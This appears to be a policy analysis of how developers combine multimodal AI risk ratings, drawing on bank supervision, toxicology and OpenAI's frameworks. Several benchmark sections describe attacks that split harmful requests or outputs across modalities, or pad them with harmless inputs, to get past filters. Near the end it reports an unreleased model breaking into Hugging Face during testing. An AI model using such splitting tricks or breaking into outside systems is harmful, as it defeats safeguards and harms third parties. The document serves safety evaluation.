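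Adding probabilities is right when harms can accumulate, but it needs numbers that safety tests rarely provide. Hardly anyone can say whether a model's chance of contributing to a catastrophe is 0.8% or 0.3%. A developer that has only labels can't add them, so it may reasonably use the highest rating instead and record how many modalities share it.

### The cost of looking for the worst result

The highest-rating rule also makes false alarms more likely. If a developer tests three safe modalities, and each test has an independent 5% chance of wrongly finding a danger, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95<sup>3</sup>, or about 14%. With ten tests, it is about 40%.

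Even without a false alarm, the highest score tends to be too high, because the modality with the worst score is often one whose score came out too high by chance. If three modalities are equally risky and their scores have normally distributed errors of the same size, the highest score will on average be about 0.85 standard deviations above the true value. If the true harm rate is 5% and each modality is tested with 1,000 independent requests, the standard deviation is about 0.7 percentage points, so the highest of the three scores would average about 5.6%. The average of the three scores does not have this bias.

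A developer can require stronger evidence from each test. Lowering each test's false-alarm rate to 1.7% brings the overall rate back to 5%, but the developer will then miss more real dangers. A test that would have caught a danger 80% of the time under the original standard would now catch it only about 65% of the time. For a severe risk, that could be worse than the extra false alarms. The developer can instead retest the worst-scoring modality with new requests and use only the new score. This removes the upward bias without raising the standard of proof, but it requires a second round of testing.

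### Why the Federal Reserve relaxed its rule

The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, used a worst-rating rule for large banking companies from 2018 until it dropped the rule in 2025. It rated each company's capital, liquidity (ready access to cash), and governance and controls as Broadly Meets Expectations, Conditionally Meets Expectations, Deficient-1 or Deficient-2, from best to worst. A company with one deficient rating lost the "well managed" status that makes it easier to enter new businesses and buy other firms. The former Fed official Randal Quarles called this rule the "ascetic principle", according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025).

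The Fed voted six to one in November 2025 to relax the rule. Under the final notice in the Federal Register (2025), a company can have one Deficient-1 rating and still count as well managed if its other two ratings are satisfactory. A company with two Deficient-1 ratings or one Deficient-2 rating still does not count as well managed.

In a Fed staff memo, *Final Notice Adopting Revisions to the Large Financial Institution Rating System*, Chaffee, Hewko and colleagues (2025) counted 17 of 36 companies as not well managed under the old test and estimated that the change would reduce the number by seven. A worst-rating rule can fail this many companies even if deficiencies are not very common. If 19% of companies were deficient in any given area, and deficiencies in the three areas were independent, about 47% of companies would have at least one. Bowman (2025), a Fed governor who supported the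 change, objected that companies were losing well-managed status despite having far more capital and liquidity than required.

Michael Barr cast the only vote against the new rule. In *Statement on Large Financial Institution Rating Framework*, Barr (2025) argued that it would give large banks less reason to fix serious management problems. Chaffee and colleagues accepted that this might happen when a company had a single Deficient-1 rating, but expected supervisors to keep pressing companies to fix their problems. The old rule had a gap in its incentives too, since a company with two deficiencies couldn't regain its status by fixing only one.

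Kugler (2025), also a Fed governor, agreed in *Statement on Large Financial Institution Rating Framework Proposal* that one isolated deficiency shouldn't decide whether a company is well managed. But Kugler pointed out that a company could have several deficiencies within one area and still count as well managed. An AI developer that tolerated one bad modality rating would run into the same problem. Problems with speech, music and sound effects would count as one bad rating if the developer rated them together as "audio", but as three if it rated them separately.

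Several commenters on the proposal said that the parent company of Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in 2023, would have counted as well managed under the new rule. The Fed replied that the collapse involved much broader failures. Another commenter blamed supervisors for focusing on minor management issues while missing serious weaknesses in capital and liquidity. If that is right, a stricter combining rule would not have helped much, because the component ratings were based on the wrong problems.

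The Fed's main defence is that a company with two sound areas is generally robust enough to survive a weakness in the third. This is plausible for a bank, because ample capital can absorb the losses from poor controls. A model's modalities don't protect each other this way, since safe text doesn't reduce the losses from a voice scam. The Fed's experience therefore supports keeping minor problems from triggering a severe rating, but it gives little reason to overlook one dangerous modality.

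### Averages and what a good score can offset

A weighted average is the natural choice for accidents in ordinary use, with each modality's share of use as its weight. In the example with text and voice, 1,000 requests lead to 52 harmful answers, 45 in text and 7 in voice. A developer that looked only at the highest rate would work on voice, even though reducing the text rate from 5% to 4% would prevent 9 harmful answers and making voice perfectly safe would prevent only 7.

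These weights change as people use the model differently. If voice grew from 10% to 50% of use, the average would rise from 5.2% to 6% without any change in the model. A developer with a limit of 5.5% would reach it when voice made up a quarter of use. The average also doesn't show how the risk is distributed. A blind person who uses only voice faces a rate of 7%, however other people use the model.

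Counting harmful answers treats them all as equally bad. To allow for differences, the developer can multiply each rate by the average damage, *s*, that a harmful answer does in that modality. With *v* as the share of use:

**Expected harm per request = *v*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>1</sub>*s*<sub>1</sub> + … + *v*<sub>n</sub>*p*<sub>n</sub>*s*<sub>n</sub>**

If a harmful spoken answer did three times as much damage as a written one, voice would account for about a third of the expected harm instead of about an eighth.

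People sometimes base the weights on importance instead of measured use. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) is a guide to combining measures of a country, such as income, unemployment and pollution, into one score. It warns that the weights in an average set how much of a gain on one measure makes up for a loss on another. A developer that gives text a weight of 0.5 and voice 0.25 may mean only that text matters twice as much, but its average also lets a two-point improvement in voice make up for a one-point deterioration in text.

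The handbook calls this property compensability and illustrates it with two imaginary countries. One scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators, and the other scores 6 on all of them. Both average 6, although life in the two countries would be very different. A geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, gives 2.14 for the first country and 6 for the second, so the first country's high score does less to make up for its three low ones.

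Copying this method unchanged for risk ratings would be a mistake, because high scores in the handbook's example are good, whereas high risk scores are bad. If 21, 1, 1 and 1 were risk scores, using a geometric mean instead of an ordinary average would lower the overall score from 6 to 2.14 and help hide the one severe risk. The developer would first have to convert the risks into safety scores, and even then the method might make little difference. For three modalities with safe-answer rates of 80%, 99% and 99%, the ordinary average is 92.7% and the geometric mean is 92.2%, and neither shows that one modality gives harmful answers a fifth of the time.

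The OECD recommends against both kinds of mean when an improvement in one respect can't make up for a loss in another. This seems to be the case for severe misuse, because one safe output doesn't undo the harm another output does to its victims.

Weights that express importance are value judgements, even when they are equal. The handbook ranks 23 countries on technological achievement using five weighting methods. Finland ranks first under all five, while Norway ranks anywhere from fifth to sixteenth. A developer can check its own ratings the same way. If every plausible set of weights leads to the same decision, the choice of weights hardly matters. Otherwise, readers should know that the decision depends on the weights.

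Equal weights can also count the same thing twice. A model's spoken answers about chemistry draw on the same knowledge as its written ones, so a developer that gives text, speech and images a third of the weight each may be giving two thirds to one underlying ability. A weighted average also assumes that the parts don't make each other worse. The handbook's counterexample is air pollutants that do more damage to plants together than the sum of their separate effects.

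Missing ratings can also make an average misleading. Suppose a developer measures harm rates of 2% for text and 4% for speech, doesn't test images, and reports the average of the two results as 3%. Treating that as the equally weighted average of all three assumes that images also have a rate of 3%. Without any evidence about images, the average of all three could be anywhere from 2% to 35%.

### Why labels can't be averaged

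A developer can average rates and probabilities directly. To average labels such as low, medium and high, someone first has to give them numbers, and the choice of numbers can decide which model looks more dangerous:

| | Text | Speech | Images | Average if low, medium, high = 1, 2, 3 | Average if low, medium, high = 1, 2, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | high | low | low | 1.67 | 4 |
| Model B | medium | medium | medium | 2 | 2 |

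Model B is worse with the first set of numbers, and model A is worse with the second. Both sets keep the labels in order, so neither fits the scale better. Model A is worse whenever "high" is worth more than 4. Choosing that number means deciding how much worse a high risk is than a medium one, which is the most important question in the comparison. People who code the labels 1, 2 and 3 out of habit make this decision without noticing.

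Rules that use only the order of the labels avoid this problem. The highest-rating rule ranks model A as worse whatever numbers the labels are given. The median, or middle rating, also does not depend on the numbers, but it ranks model B as worse, because the median is low for model A and medium for model B. A rule can therefore respect the order of the labels and still be unsuitable. The median would be a poor guide to misuse because it ignores the highest-rated modality, which is the one a misuser would choose.

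Organisations average labels anyway. US bank supervisors rate banks from 1 to 5 on six components, and Independent Banker's *Comment Letter to the Fed and FDIC on RFI Concerning CAMELS Ratings* says a weighted average of these ratings is an important influence on what a community bank pays for deposit insurance. Averaging is easier to defend in banking because regulators can check the averages against later bank failures and adjust the formula. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes against which to check theirs.

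Multiplying or cross-tabulating labels causes similar trouble. A risk matrix is a table that combines likelihood and severity labels into an overall priority. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, noted that organisations used these tables in areas ranging from terrorism to road building, but that little research had rigorously tested whether they improved decisions.

In the following invented matrix, a likelihood is high if it is over 50%, and a loss is high if it is over $50 million. The priority is low if both are low and medium if only one is high.

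| | Likelihood | Loss | Priority in the matrix | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud by voice | 45% (low) | $45 million (low) | low | $20.3 million |
| Fraud by image | 60% (high) | $10 million (low) | medium | $6 million |

The matrix gives image fraud the higher priority, although its expected loss is less than a third as large. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* warns that when the least likely events do the most damage, as is common in terrorism, a matrix can give worse results than choosing at random. Many of the risks that worry AI developers probably follow the same pattern. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), which comes from car safety and security research, uses such errors to argue for quantitative methods.

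Labels have a practical advantage when people know little, because they don't imply a precise estimate. A developer can do correct arithmetic with a 0.8% probability of catastrophe, but the result is only as good as that estimate. Developers with good measurements should combine them before assigning a label, and those with only labels should avoid doing arithmetic on them.

### Judgement by a panel

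A panel can consider all the ratings and the evidence behind them without using fixed weights. The best-documented example is the system for rating US banks, known as CAMELS after its six components: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners rate each component from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) and give the bank a composite rating on the same scale.

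The Federal Reserve's *Overall Conclusions Regarding Condition of the Bank* (1997) states that a bank's composite rating is not an arithmetic average of its component ratings. Examiners may give some components more weight depending on the bank's situation, and they give management "special consideration". *Composite Rating and Supervisory Actions*, a guide for bankers, explains that poor management can affect every part of a bank, and that bad loans and other asset problems can have a "domino" effect. The extra weight thus reflects how problems spread, which an average with fixed weights would not account for.

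The examiners can usually make the composite only one level better than the worst component. A bank with a composite of 2 should generally have no component worse than 3, and a bank with a composite of 3 should have none worse than 4. A bank with five components rated 1 and one rated 4 has an average of 1.5, but its composite should generally be no better than 3. This is a softer version of the highest-rating rule, in which good ratings can offset a bad one by a single level.

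A panel judging an AI model could consider things that no formula includes, such as a weak test, an untested modality, a high rating that comes from a test with a known fault, or a suspicion that two outputs are more dangerous together. But outsiders can't repeat its reasoning, and a panel that works for the developer may be under pressure to approve a launch. Two panels might also reach different conclusions from the same ratings.

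A panel may also give some ratings more weight than others without saying so. US bank supervisors examined their ratings from 2000 to 2025, and the Federal Register (2026) reports that management appeared to be the most influential component, particularly in recent years. Banks had complained that examiners gave it too much weight. Supervisors could detect this pattern because they had 25 years of ratings for many banks. An AI company that releases a few major models a year would need a long time to discover whether its panel always follows the text rating.

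The same notice cites research in which examiners' ratings were more informative about bank failures than balance-sheet figures alone. This is some evidence in favour of expert assessment, but it doesn't show that a panel combines six ratings better than a formula would. A fair test would apply both methods to the same component ratings and compare how well they predicted failures.

The supervisors proposed changes to CAMELS in May 2026 and took comments until August 17. The changes would remove the special consideration for management and the statement that the composite is not an arithmetic average, though examiners could still give some components more weight. The supervisors also asked whether examiners should have to justify the composite further when one component drives it. For the bank with five 1s and a 4, the existing limit makes the 4 decisive, so under that requirement examiners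 would have to justify a result that the system's own definitions call for.

The proposal would also require examiners to document and explain any factor they rely on from outside the published list, a rule that would be easy to adopt for AI. A safety panel that followed it could still depart from a formula, but readers could see where it had done so and judge whether the reason was good enough.

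## Can modalities be more dangerous together than apart?

A combining rule starts from what a model can do in each modality separately, but some harms need two modalities at once. A written claim that a politician took a bribe may convince few people, and a forged photograph of two men passing an envelope may also convince few. The photograph might convince many more with the claim as its caption.

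The interaction effect is the part of a combined risk that the separate risks do not predict.

### Calculating an interaction

To measure an interaction between text and images, a tester needs the rate of harm with the text alone, with the image alone, with both and with neither. The rate with neither is the baseline, which includes harm that would happen anyway, as when people already believed a false claim.

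**Interaction = combined rate − text rate − image rate + baseline**

Each separate rate includes the baseline, so subtracting both rates removes it twice. The combined rate contains it only once, so the formula adds one baseline back.

Suppose text alone deceives 2% of people, an image alone deceives 3%, both together deceive 15%, and the baseline is zero. The interaction is 15 − 2 − 3 + 0 = 10 percentage points. The highest-rating rule would give 3%, a fifth of the true figure, and adding the two rates would give 5%.

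Interactions can also be zero or negative, as in these invented cases with a baseline of zero:

| Text | Image | Both | Interaction | Highest single rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 15% | +10 points | 3% |
| 2% | 3% | 5% | 0 | 3% |
| 10% | 12% | 14% | −8 points | 12% |

In the second case there is no interaction, but the highest-rating rule still understates the risk. In the third, the interaction is negative, yet the combination does more harm than either output alone. High rates for the separate outputs also limit how large the interaction can be. If text alone works on 60% of people and images alone on 70%, the interaction can't be above −30 points, because the combined rate can't exceed 100%. A tester should therefore publish all four rates as well as the interaction.

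Measuring an interaction precisely takes many trials. With 100 independent trials in each of the four conditions, the 10-point interaction has a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 18 points. With 1,000 per condition, the interval narrows to about 7 to 13. An interaction combines the errors of four rates, rather than the two in a simple difference, so measuring it with the same precision takes about four times as many trials in total.

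### Harmless inputs that make a harmful request

Most of the evidence on combined modalities concerns a model's inputs. *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) tests models with pairs of text and pictures that are harmless separately but dangerous together. In one example, the picture shows the ground from a rooftop and the text asks the model to encourage exploring new worlds. Together they suggest that the user may be about to jump, and a safe model would try to dissuade the user.

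The researchers wrote 167 cases by hand and produced another 102 with help from GPT-4o. Such cases are hard to invent. GPT-4o wrote 1,019 questions from a sample of 2,000 images, and all but those 102 failed the checks. In one check, a model answered each question without its picture, and the researchers dropped the question if the answer was unsafe.

The researchers tested 15 models on the handwritten cases, and 13 gave safe answers less than half the time. The best, GPT-4V, was safe about 53% of the time. If the text alone and the picture alone would almost never have led to an unsafe answer, as the researchers intended, then nearly all of GPT-4V's 47% failure rate comes from combining the two. But they deliberately chose cases with this property, so the figure doesn't show how often ordinary users would run into the problem.

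Newer models still have some trouble with such requests. In *UniSAFE*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) adapted descriptions of harmful content into seven kinds of task, with different descriptions for written and image output. GPT-5 gave harmful written answers in 6.2% of cases when the request was all text, and in 12.7% when it was split between text and an image that each looked harmless. The 6.2% can't be used as the text rate in the formula, though, because the all-text requests contain the whole harmful idea, not just the written half.

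Combining inputs made GPT-5 more likely to produce harmful images, but not Gemini 2.5. GPT-5 produced harmful images in 26.4% of cases from text alone and in 34.8% when it had to merge two harmless pictures. For Gemini 2.5, the rates were 44.0% and 43.5%.

### One harmful request in several forms

Omni-SafetyBench, the test by Pan and colleagues that scores only requests the model understood, repeats a harmful request across several inputs instead of dividing it among them. Of its 24 forms, four use one modality, eight add a picture, video or speech to text, and twelve combine text and speech with a picture or video. Pan and colleagues judge only the model's written answer.

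They also measure how evenly a model's safeguards work across the 24 forms. If σ is the standard deviation of its 24 safety scores:

**Consistency = e<sup>−5σ</sup>**

A model with the same score in every form gets 1, and one whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 gets 0.61. The table gives the share of understood requests that led to harmful answers, followed by the two summary scores, for six of the 11 models:

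| Model | One modality | Two | Three | Average safety score | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.3% | 9.3% | 11.3% | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.8% | 19.8% | 27.5% | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.9% | 20.5% | 28.8% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 11.2% | 21.5% | 24.2% | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 17.6% | 47.3% | 60.2% | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Unified-IO 2 | 60.3% | 57.8% | 64.9% | 0.30 | 0.83 |

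Only Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Omni scored above 0.6 on both summary measures. Unified-IO 2 has the highest consistency of all 11 models because it is about equally unsafe in every form, so consistency alone does not indicate safety.

Later models are not clearly better. With three modalities, Gemini 3 Pro gave harmful answers more than twice as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro, although their average safety scores are the same. This comparison calls for some caution because the published figures for Gemini 3 Pro are inconsistent. Pan and colleagues report a safety score of 0.75 for it with three modalities, but applying their formula to their published rates gives about 0.64. Averaging over the twelve forms can't explain the gap.

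Seven of the 11 models did worst on a form with three modalities, but the other four did worst on a form with two, so more modalities did not always mean more danger.

For one model, MiniCPM-o 2.6, Pan and colleagues published enough to estimate an interaction. They tested it with text alone, with a picture of the key words added, with speech added, and with both added. They then repeated the tests after two kinds of extra safety training. Treating text alone as the baseline gives these results:

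| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | Text | Text and picture | Text and speech | All three | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.6% | 62.3% | 49.8% | 61.3% | −35 points |
| Trained on text examples | 5.7% | 40.5% | 26.8% | 40.1% | −21 points |
| Trained on picture-and-text examples | 5.6% | 13.6% | 16.9% | 25.2% | about 0 |

These interactions are approximate, because the wording of the text changes between forms and each rate covers only the requests that the model understood.

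In the original model, the picture alone defeated most of the safeguards, and speech added nothing. The highest-rating rule would have predicted a rate of 62.3% for the combined inputs, close to the true 61.3%. After training on picture-and-text examples, every rate was much lower, but the rule would have underestimated the combined rate, predicting 16.9% when it was 25.2%. Improving the safeguards against each input can therefore make the effect of combining them more important.

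### When the outputs combine

Outputs can also combine, and the combination reaches the victim. A fraudster could add a cloned voice to a realistic video, or a model could split dangerous instructions between a paragraph and a diagram.

Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Unification Come at a Cost?*, give an example of how splitting harmful content between text and image could defeat a filter. An instruction to open a panel and disconnect the red wire seems harmless, but is dangerous if the panel belongs to high-voltage equipment. They therefore judge each output both by itself and alongside the user's intent. If a model wrote the instruction and drew the equipment, a text filter and an image filter might each pass their half. But Peng and colleagues, like Lee and colleagues, test text and image outputs separately. *SafeGen-Bench* (2026) also focuses on combined inputs, giving five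 video generators a picture and a text prompt together.

Two other 2026 benchmarks do examine combined outputs. *UnifiedAttack* (Luo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) contains 495 requests that call for both text and a matching image, including 92 for fake evidence such as forged documents. Before the researchers tried to bypass the safeguards, five models produced harmful combinations for 24% to 44% of the requests.

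Each of these figures is a combined rate, with no text-only or image-only rate to compare it with. The researchers used an AI model to select requests for which a picture should make the result more harmful, but they did this before any model had produced a picture. They therefore assumed an interaction without measuring it. If the text alone would have been harmful for 20% of requests and the image alone for 10%, a combined rate of 26% would mean a negative interaction.

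Jiang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Multi2AV-Safety*, tested four generators that produce video with sound. Their 11,024 requests cover all 11 ways of combining two or more of text, images, audio and video as inputs. In 1,450 requests, every input is harmless by itself. The table shows how often those requests led to a harmful clip:

| Generator | Two inputs | Three inputs | Four inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
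| LTX-2 | 85.7% | 77.5% | 60.0% |
| Seedance 2.0 | 24.3% | 44.5% | 74.0% |
| MiniMax-H3 | 61.9% | 66.0% | 70.0% |
| daVinci-MagiHuman | 67.0% | 76.0% | not tested |

Seedance 2.0 became much more dangerous as the number of inputs rose, while LTX-2 became less dangerous. The last column is based on only 50 requests, but chance is unlikely to explain two trends this large.

Extra harmless inputs can also hide a harmful one from a filter. When Jiang and colleagues added more and more harmless inputs around the same harmful one, the share of requests that one filter caught fell from 79% to 60%, and another's fell from 73% to 56%.

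Three experts judged each of the 32,592 clips and agreed unanimously on 96%. The researchers had first tried three AI judges, which agreed unanimously on only 62% and missed some harm that depended on sound and picture together. Developers that rely on AI graders could therefore miss the cases a combined test should find.

The experts gave each clip a single verdict, so we can't tell from their results whether the harm came from the sound, the picture or the combination. Finding out would take more labour but no new clips. One group could watch with the sound off, a second could only listen, and a third could watch with the sound on. Their verdicts, plus a baseline from harmless clips, would give all four rates.

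Research on deepfakes (realistic fakes of people) comes closer to measuring the effect on an audience. In *BabelFake* (2026), fake videos made with one method deceived people 17.4% of the time with a synthetic voice and 66.7% of the time with real audio. Improving only a model's voice could therefore make its videos much more deceptive.

*Is Seeing Believing?* (2026) has the most suitable design because it tests fake visuals and fake narration both separately and together. In its third study, only the combination made a video significantly less credible than the original. The researchers interpret this as a small additive effect, meaning that the effects of the two fakes add up with little interaction. The result suggests that a second fake output can sometimes give the first one away. But the study measured how credible people found a video, which is only one part of the harm a fake could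 do.

There is very little evidence on combined outputs. None of these benchmarks gives the harm rates for one model's text, its images and both together, or for its sound, its video and both together, so they do not yet show whether large interactions between outputs are common or rare.

### How toxicologists assess mixtures

Toxicologists have a similar problem when people take in several chemicals at once. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) often uses a hazard index, which divides the exposure to each chemical, *E*, by the limit for that chemical, *L*, and adds the fractions:

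**Hazard index = *E*<sub>1</sub> ÷ *L*<sub>1</sub> + … + *E*<sub>n</sub> ÷ *L*<sub>n</sub>**

In a fact sheet on drinking water, EPA (2024) set a maximum index of 1 for mixtures of certain PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals. The index divides the amount of each chemical by its health-based limit and adds the results. The limit for GenX, one of these chemicals, is 10 parts per trillion. Water with 6 parts per trillion of GenX and half the limit of another of these chemicals has an index of 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, so it fails even though each chemical is within its own limit. EPA proposed repealing this rule in May 2026, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water*, but EPA's general guidance on mixtures also includes the index.

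The basic index assumes that the chemicals do not interact. A second version adjusts it for known interactions between pairs. *Chemical Mixtures* gives the example of a chemical that damages the liver, which then can't break down a second chemical that harms the heart. An assessor judges how strong the evidence is for each pair's interaction, and assumes that interactions among three chemicals matter less than those between two.

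Hertzberg, Teuschler and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of the Interaction-Based Hazard Index Formula Using Data on Four Trihalomethanes*, checked this version against toxicity data on four chemicals, tested singly, in pairs and all together. Its predictions for one liver enzyme were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, but the adjustment was generally in the right direction. The interactions were negative, so the mixture was less toxic than simple addition would suggest.

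The hazard index is a useful precedent for AI in one respect, because a mixture can fail it even when every part passes, which can't happen under the highest-rating rule. A developer could also copy the practice of recording which pairs are known to interact.

The arithmetic is harder to apply to AI ratings. EPA can divide a measured concentration by a measured limit, but a "low" persuasion rating isn't a known fraction of a limit. Adding the fractions also makes most sense for chemicals that harm the body in similar ways, and a misleading article and a cloned voice may do different kinds of harm. A misuser can also try many combinations of modalities and keep the one that works, whereas chemicals in a river aren't combined deliberately.

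The assumption about groups of three could also fail badly. Suppose a bank checks a customer's identity document, face and voice. A criminal who can forge all three succeeds 20% of the time, but one who can forge only one or two always fails. The harm rate would be zero for each one alone and for each pair, so a method based on pairs would miss the whole risk.

Toxicologists use formulas to estimate a mixture's risk only when they lack better data. *Supplementary Guidance for Conducting Health Risk Assessment of Chemical Mixtures* (Choudhury, Cogliano and colleagues, 2000) puts data on the mixture itself first, then data on a similar mixture, and then data on the separate chemicals. Formulas based on the separate chemicals are common largely because nobody can test every mixture, as *Evaluation of a Proportional Response Addition Approach to Mixture Risk Assessment* points out.

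### Why separate ratings are not enough

A rule that uses only the separate text, voice and image ratings can't detect whether modalities are more dangerous together. For example, two models could each produce text that deceives 2% of people and images that deceive 3%. When someone misuses the text and images together, the first model's combined outputs might deceive 3% of people and the second's 15%. Any formula that uses only the separate rates must give both models the same result, so it will be wrong about at least one of them. Changing the weights or using the highest rating instead of an average doesn't fix this.

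Separate ratings for text, voice and image don't show whether the modalities are more dangerous together, so a panel that either suspects or rules out an interaction is relying on more than the ratings. The developer has to test the combination it plans to release to find out how dangerous it is.

### Choosing which combinations to test

A model with *n* kinds of output can combine two or more of them in 2<sup>n</sup> − *n* − 1 ways, which is 4 for three kinds and 11 for four. If the model also accepts four kinds of input, a request can use one or more of them in 15 ways, which makes 165 cases (15 × 11) for every risk category. Few developers could test every case as thoroughly as Jiang and colleagues, who needed nearly 98,000 expert judgements for four generators.

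A tester can first remove combinations that nobody could obtain from the product. This may shorten the list less than expected, because a user can request a voice recording and a video separately and join them with ordinary editing software.

Next, the tester should take each harm and ask what a second output would add. A picture might serve as evidence for a false story, or a diagram might supply a step that the text leaves out. Luo and colleagues selected their requests by asking whether the task needs a picture, whether the picture would make the harm worse, and whether the model could draw it. These questions are a good guide. The tester can test pairs that add little, such as computer code with a spoken version of it, later. Since these judgments are guesses, the tester should also use part of the budget to test combinations chosen at random.

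It makes sense to begin with every output switched on and let skilled testers use any combination. Requiring them to use every output in each attempt would be a mistake, because a smaller combination can be more dangerous, as LTX-2 was with two inputs rather than four. If the testers fail to elicit anything harmful, they will probably have tried many of the smaller combinations. If they succeed, they can repeat the same requests with one output switched off at a time to find which outputs the harm depends on.

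For the combinations that matter most, the tester should measure all four rates and use different judges for each condition, because someone who has already watched a fake video can't fairly judge its soundtrack alone.

Later changes to the model may require new tests, but only of combinations that include a changed output. Four outputs can be combined in 11 ways, and each output appears in 7 of them. A developer that upgrades the voice therefore has 7 combinations to reconsider, and doesn't need to retest the other 4 if nothing else has changed.

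## How do published safety frameworks treat ratings that disagree?

None of the main safety frameworks has a rule for a model whose speech is riskier than its writing, even though developers publish these frameworks to set rules for severe risks before test results come in. The frameworks rate models by risk category and leave close decisions to senior people in the company. European law mentions modalities, but only as one factor in deciding which models face its strictest duties.

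### Separate gates at OpenAI

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It has no ratings for text, speech or images, and no overall rating like the "medium" that GPT-4o received in 2024. Each category has its own thresholds, and a High rating brings only the protections listed for that category:

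| Category rated High | Protections OpenAI requires |
|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | security controls; safeguards against misuse before outside release |
| Cybersecurity | both of these; safeguards against the model causing harm by itself, before large-scale use inside the company |
| AI self-improvement | security controls |

A model rated High in several categories needs the protections for all of them, and OpenAI can release it only once the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk in each. On a pass-or-fail scale, this gives the same answer as the highest-rating rule, because a good result in biology can't make up for a bad one in cybersecurity. Unlike a single label, separate ratings let OpenAI match the protections to the danger.

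The wording of OpenAI's thresholds also suggests how to treat modalities that disagree. A model is High in biology if it "can provide" meaningful help to a novice, so a model that gave that help in speech but not in writing would still meet the definition. Some thresholds also join two abilities with "or". For example, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal. OpenAI therefore already uses the highest rating across different abilities within a category. It has never written down that the same rule applies across different outputs, but it would be strange to read "can" as "can in text".

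The framework also puts biological and chemical threats in one category. OpenAI tests mainly for biological threats, which it reasons could be more severe, and uses those results as the indicator for both. A developer that followed this precedent for modalities would test text and apply the result to speech, which is reasonable for laboratory knowledge but not for impersonation.

Adding a voice to an existing model can trigger a new assessment, but doesn't always. OpenAI's framework covers any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold whose risks the company's existing Safeguards Reports don't address. One of its examples is a significant new feature that means an earlier report on the model's capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applies. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework applies.

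This is roughly how OpenAI has handled its separate voice and image models. It decided that the GPT-Live voice models could not plausibly count as High by themselves, but gave ChatGPT Images 2.0 High-level biological protections. In effect, OpenAI has been judging modalities one product at a time, which works while each product has its own model and system card but gives no procedure for a single model whose outputs deserve different ratings.

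OpenAI's framework recognises that abilities can be more dangerous together. It warns that a model with High cyber capability that can also work for long periods without direction might get past the company's technical controls, which would weaken OpenAI's protection against every other risk. The framework has no similar warning about combinations of outputs. The closest provision is a type of safeguard called "system architecture", in which a model can't cause harm because it lacks the necessary output channels. OpenAI lists this as a protection against a model acting harmfully by itself, though withholding an output could also limit misuse.

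### Persuasion leaves the framework and returns

GPT-4o's text and voice ratings differed on persuasion, which OpenAI removed from the Preparedness Framework in 2025. The framework now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with 2021 tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A risk is severe if it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

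OpenAI concluded that persuasion didn't meet these criteria. It said that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as standards for labelling where content came from. The company still prohibits using its products to manipulate political views, studies how persuasive its models are, and investigates influence campaigns. But persuasion no longer has a threshold, so a difference in persuasiveness between a model's text and voice would have no formal consequence under the framework.

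The high bar for severity partly explains why the frameworks leave out modalities altogether. In the categories that meet it, harm depends mostly on knowledge and code, so hearing an answer instead of reading it often makes little difference. The harms most closely tied to a voice or a picture, such as fraud with a cloned voice or sexual images of real people, can ruin lives without approaching thousands of deaths. A framework for catastrophes can reasonably leave these harms to other policies, but its ratings then shouldn't be read as covering all the risks of a voice or image product.

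OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. In May 2026, it brought back persuasion as a risk category under the name "harmful manipulation". This is one of four categories in the framework, and it includes influence operations and election interference. The framework also uses a lower bar for severe harm, under which a risk can count if a model would materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

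The other three categories (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over a model) each have three tiers. For cyberattacks and weapons, the second and third tiers closely follow the wording of High and Critical in the Preparedness Framework. The first tier describes weaker abilities, so OpenAI again has a published level below High, a year after it dropped "low" and "medium".

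OpenAI sets no tiers for harmful manipulation. It calls its approach "exploratory" and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand. This makes sense for influence operations, since an investigator may learn more from a network of fake accounts than from any single answer. But monitoring can't help OpenAI decide whether to release a new voice, because it produces no evidence until people are using that voice. If OpenAI had used this approach in 2024, it would not have needed to compare GPT-4o's text and speech before releasing either.

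The 2026 document also has a useful principle for missing evidence. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. Under the same principle, an untested voice output would count as above the threshold, rather than as "low", until someone had a good argument that it was below. The document does not apply the principle to modalities, and doing so for every output in every category would be expensive. It would be most valuable where the form of the output could plausibly change the harm.

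### A promised rewrite

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would change the Preparedness Framework. It did so because one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing, and because it had early evidence that Astra, then still in development, might be Critical in cybersecurity. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it needed a broader approach and would "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards during training as well as deployment.

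The announcement covers monitoring, alignment (making models behave as intended) and the security of research systems. Nothing in it suggests that OpenAI plans to rate text, voice and image separately or to publish a rule for combining the ratings.

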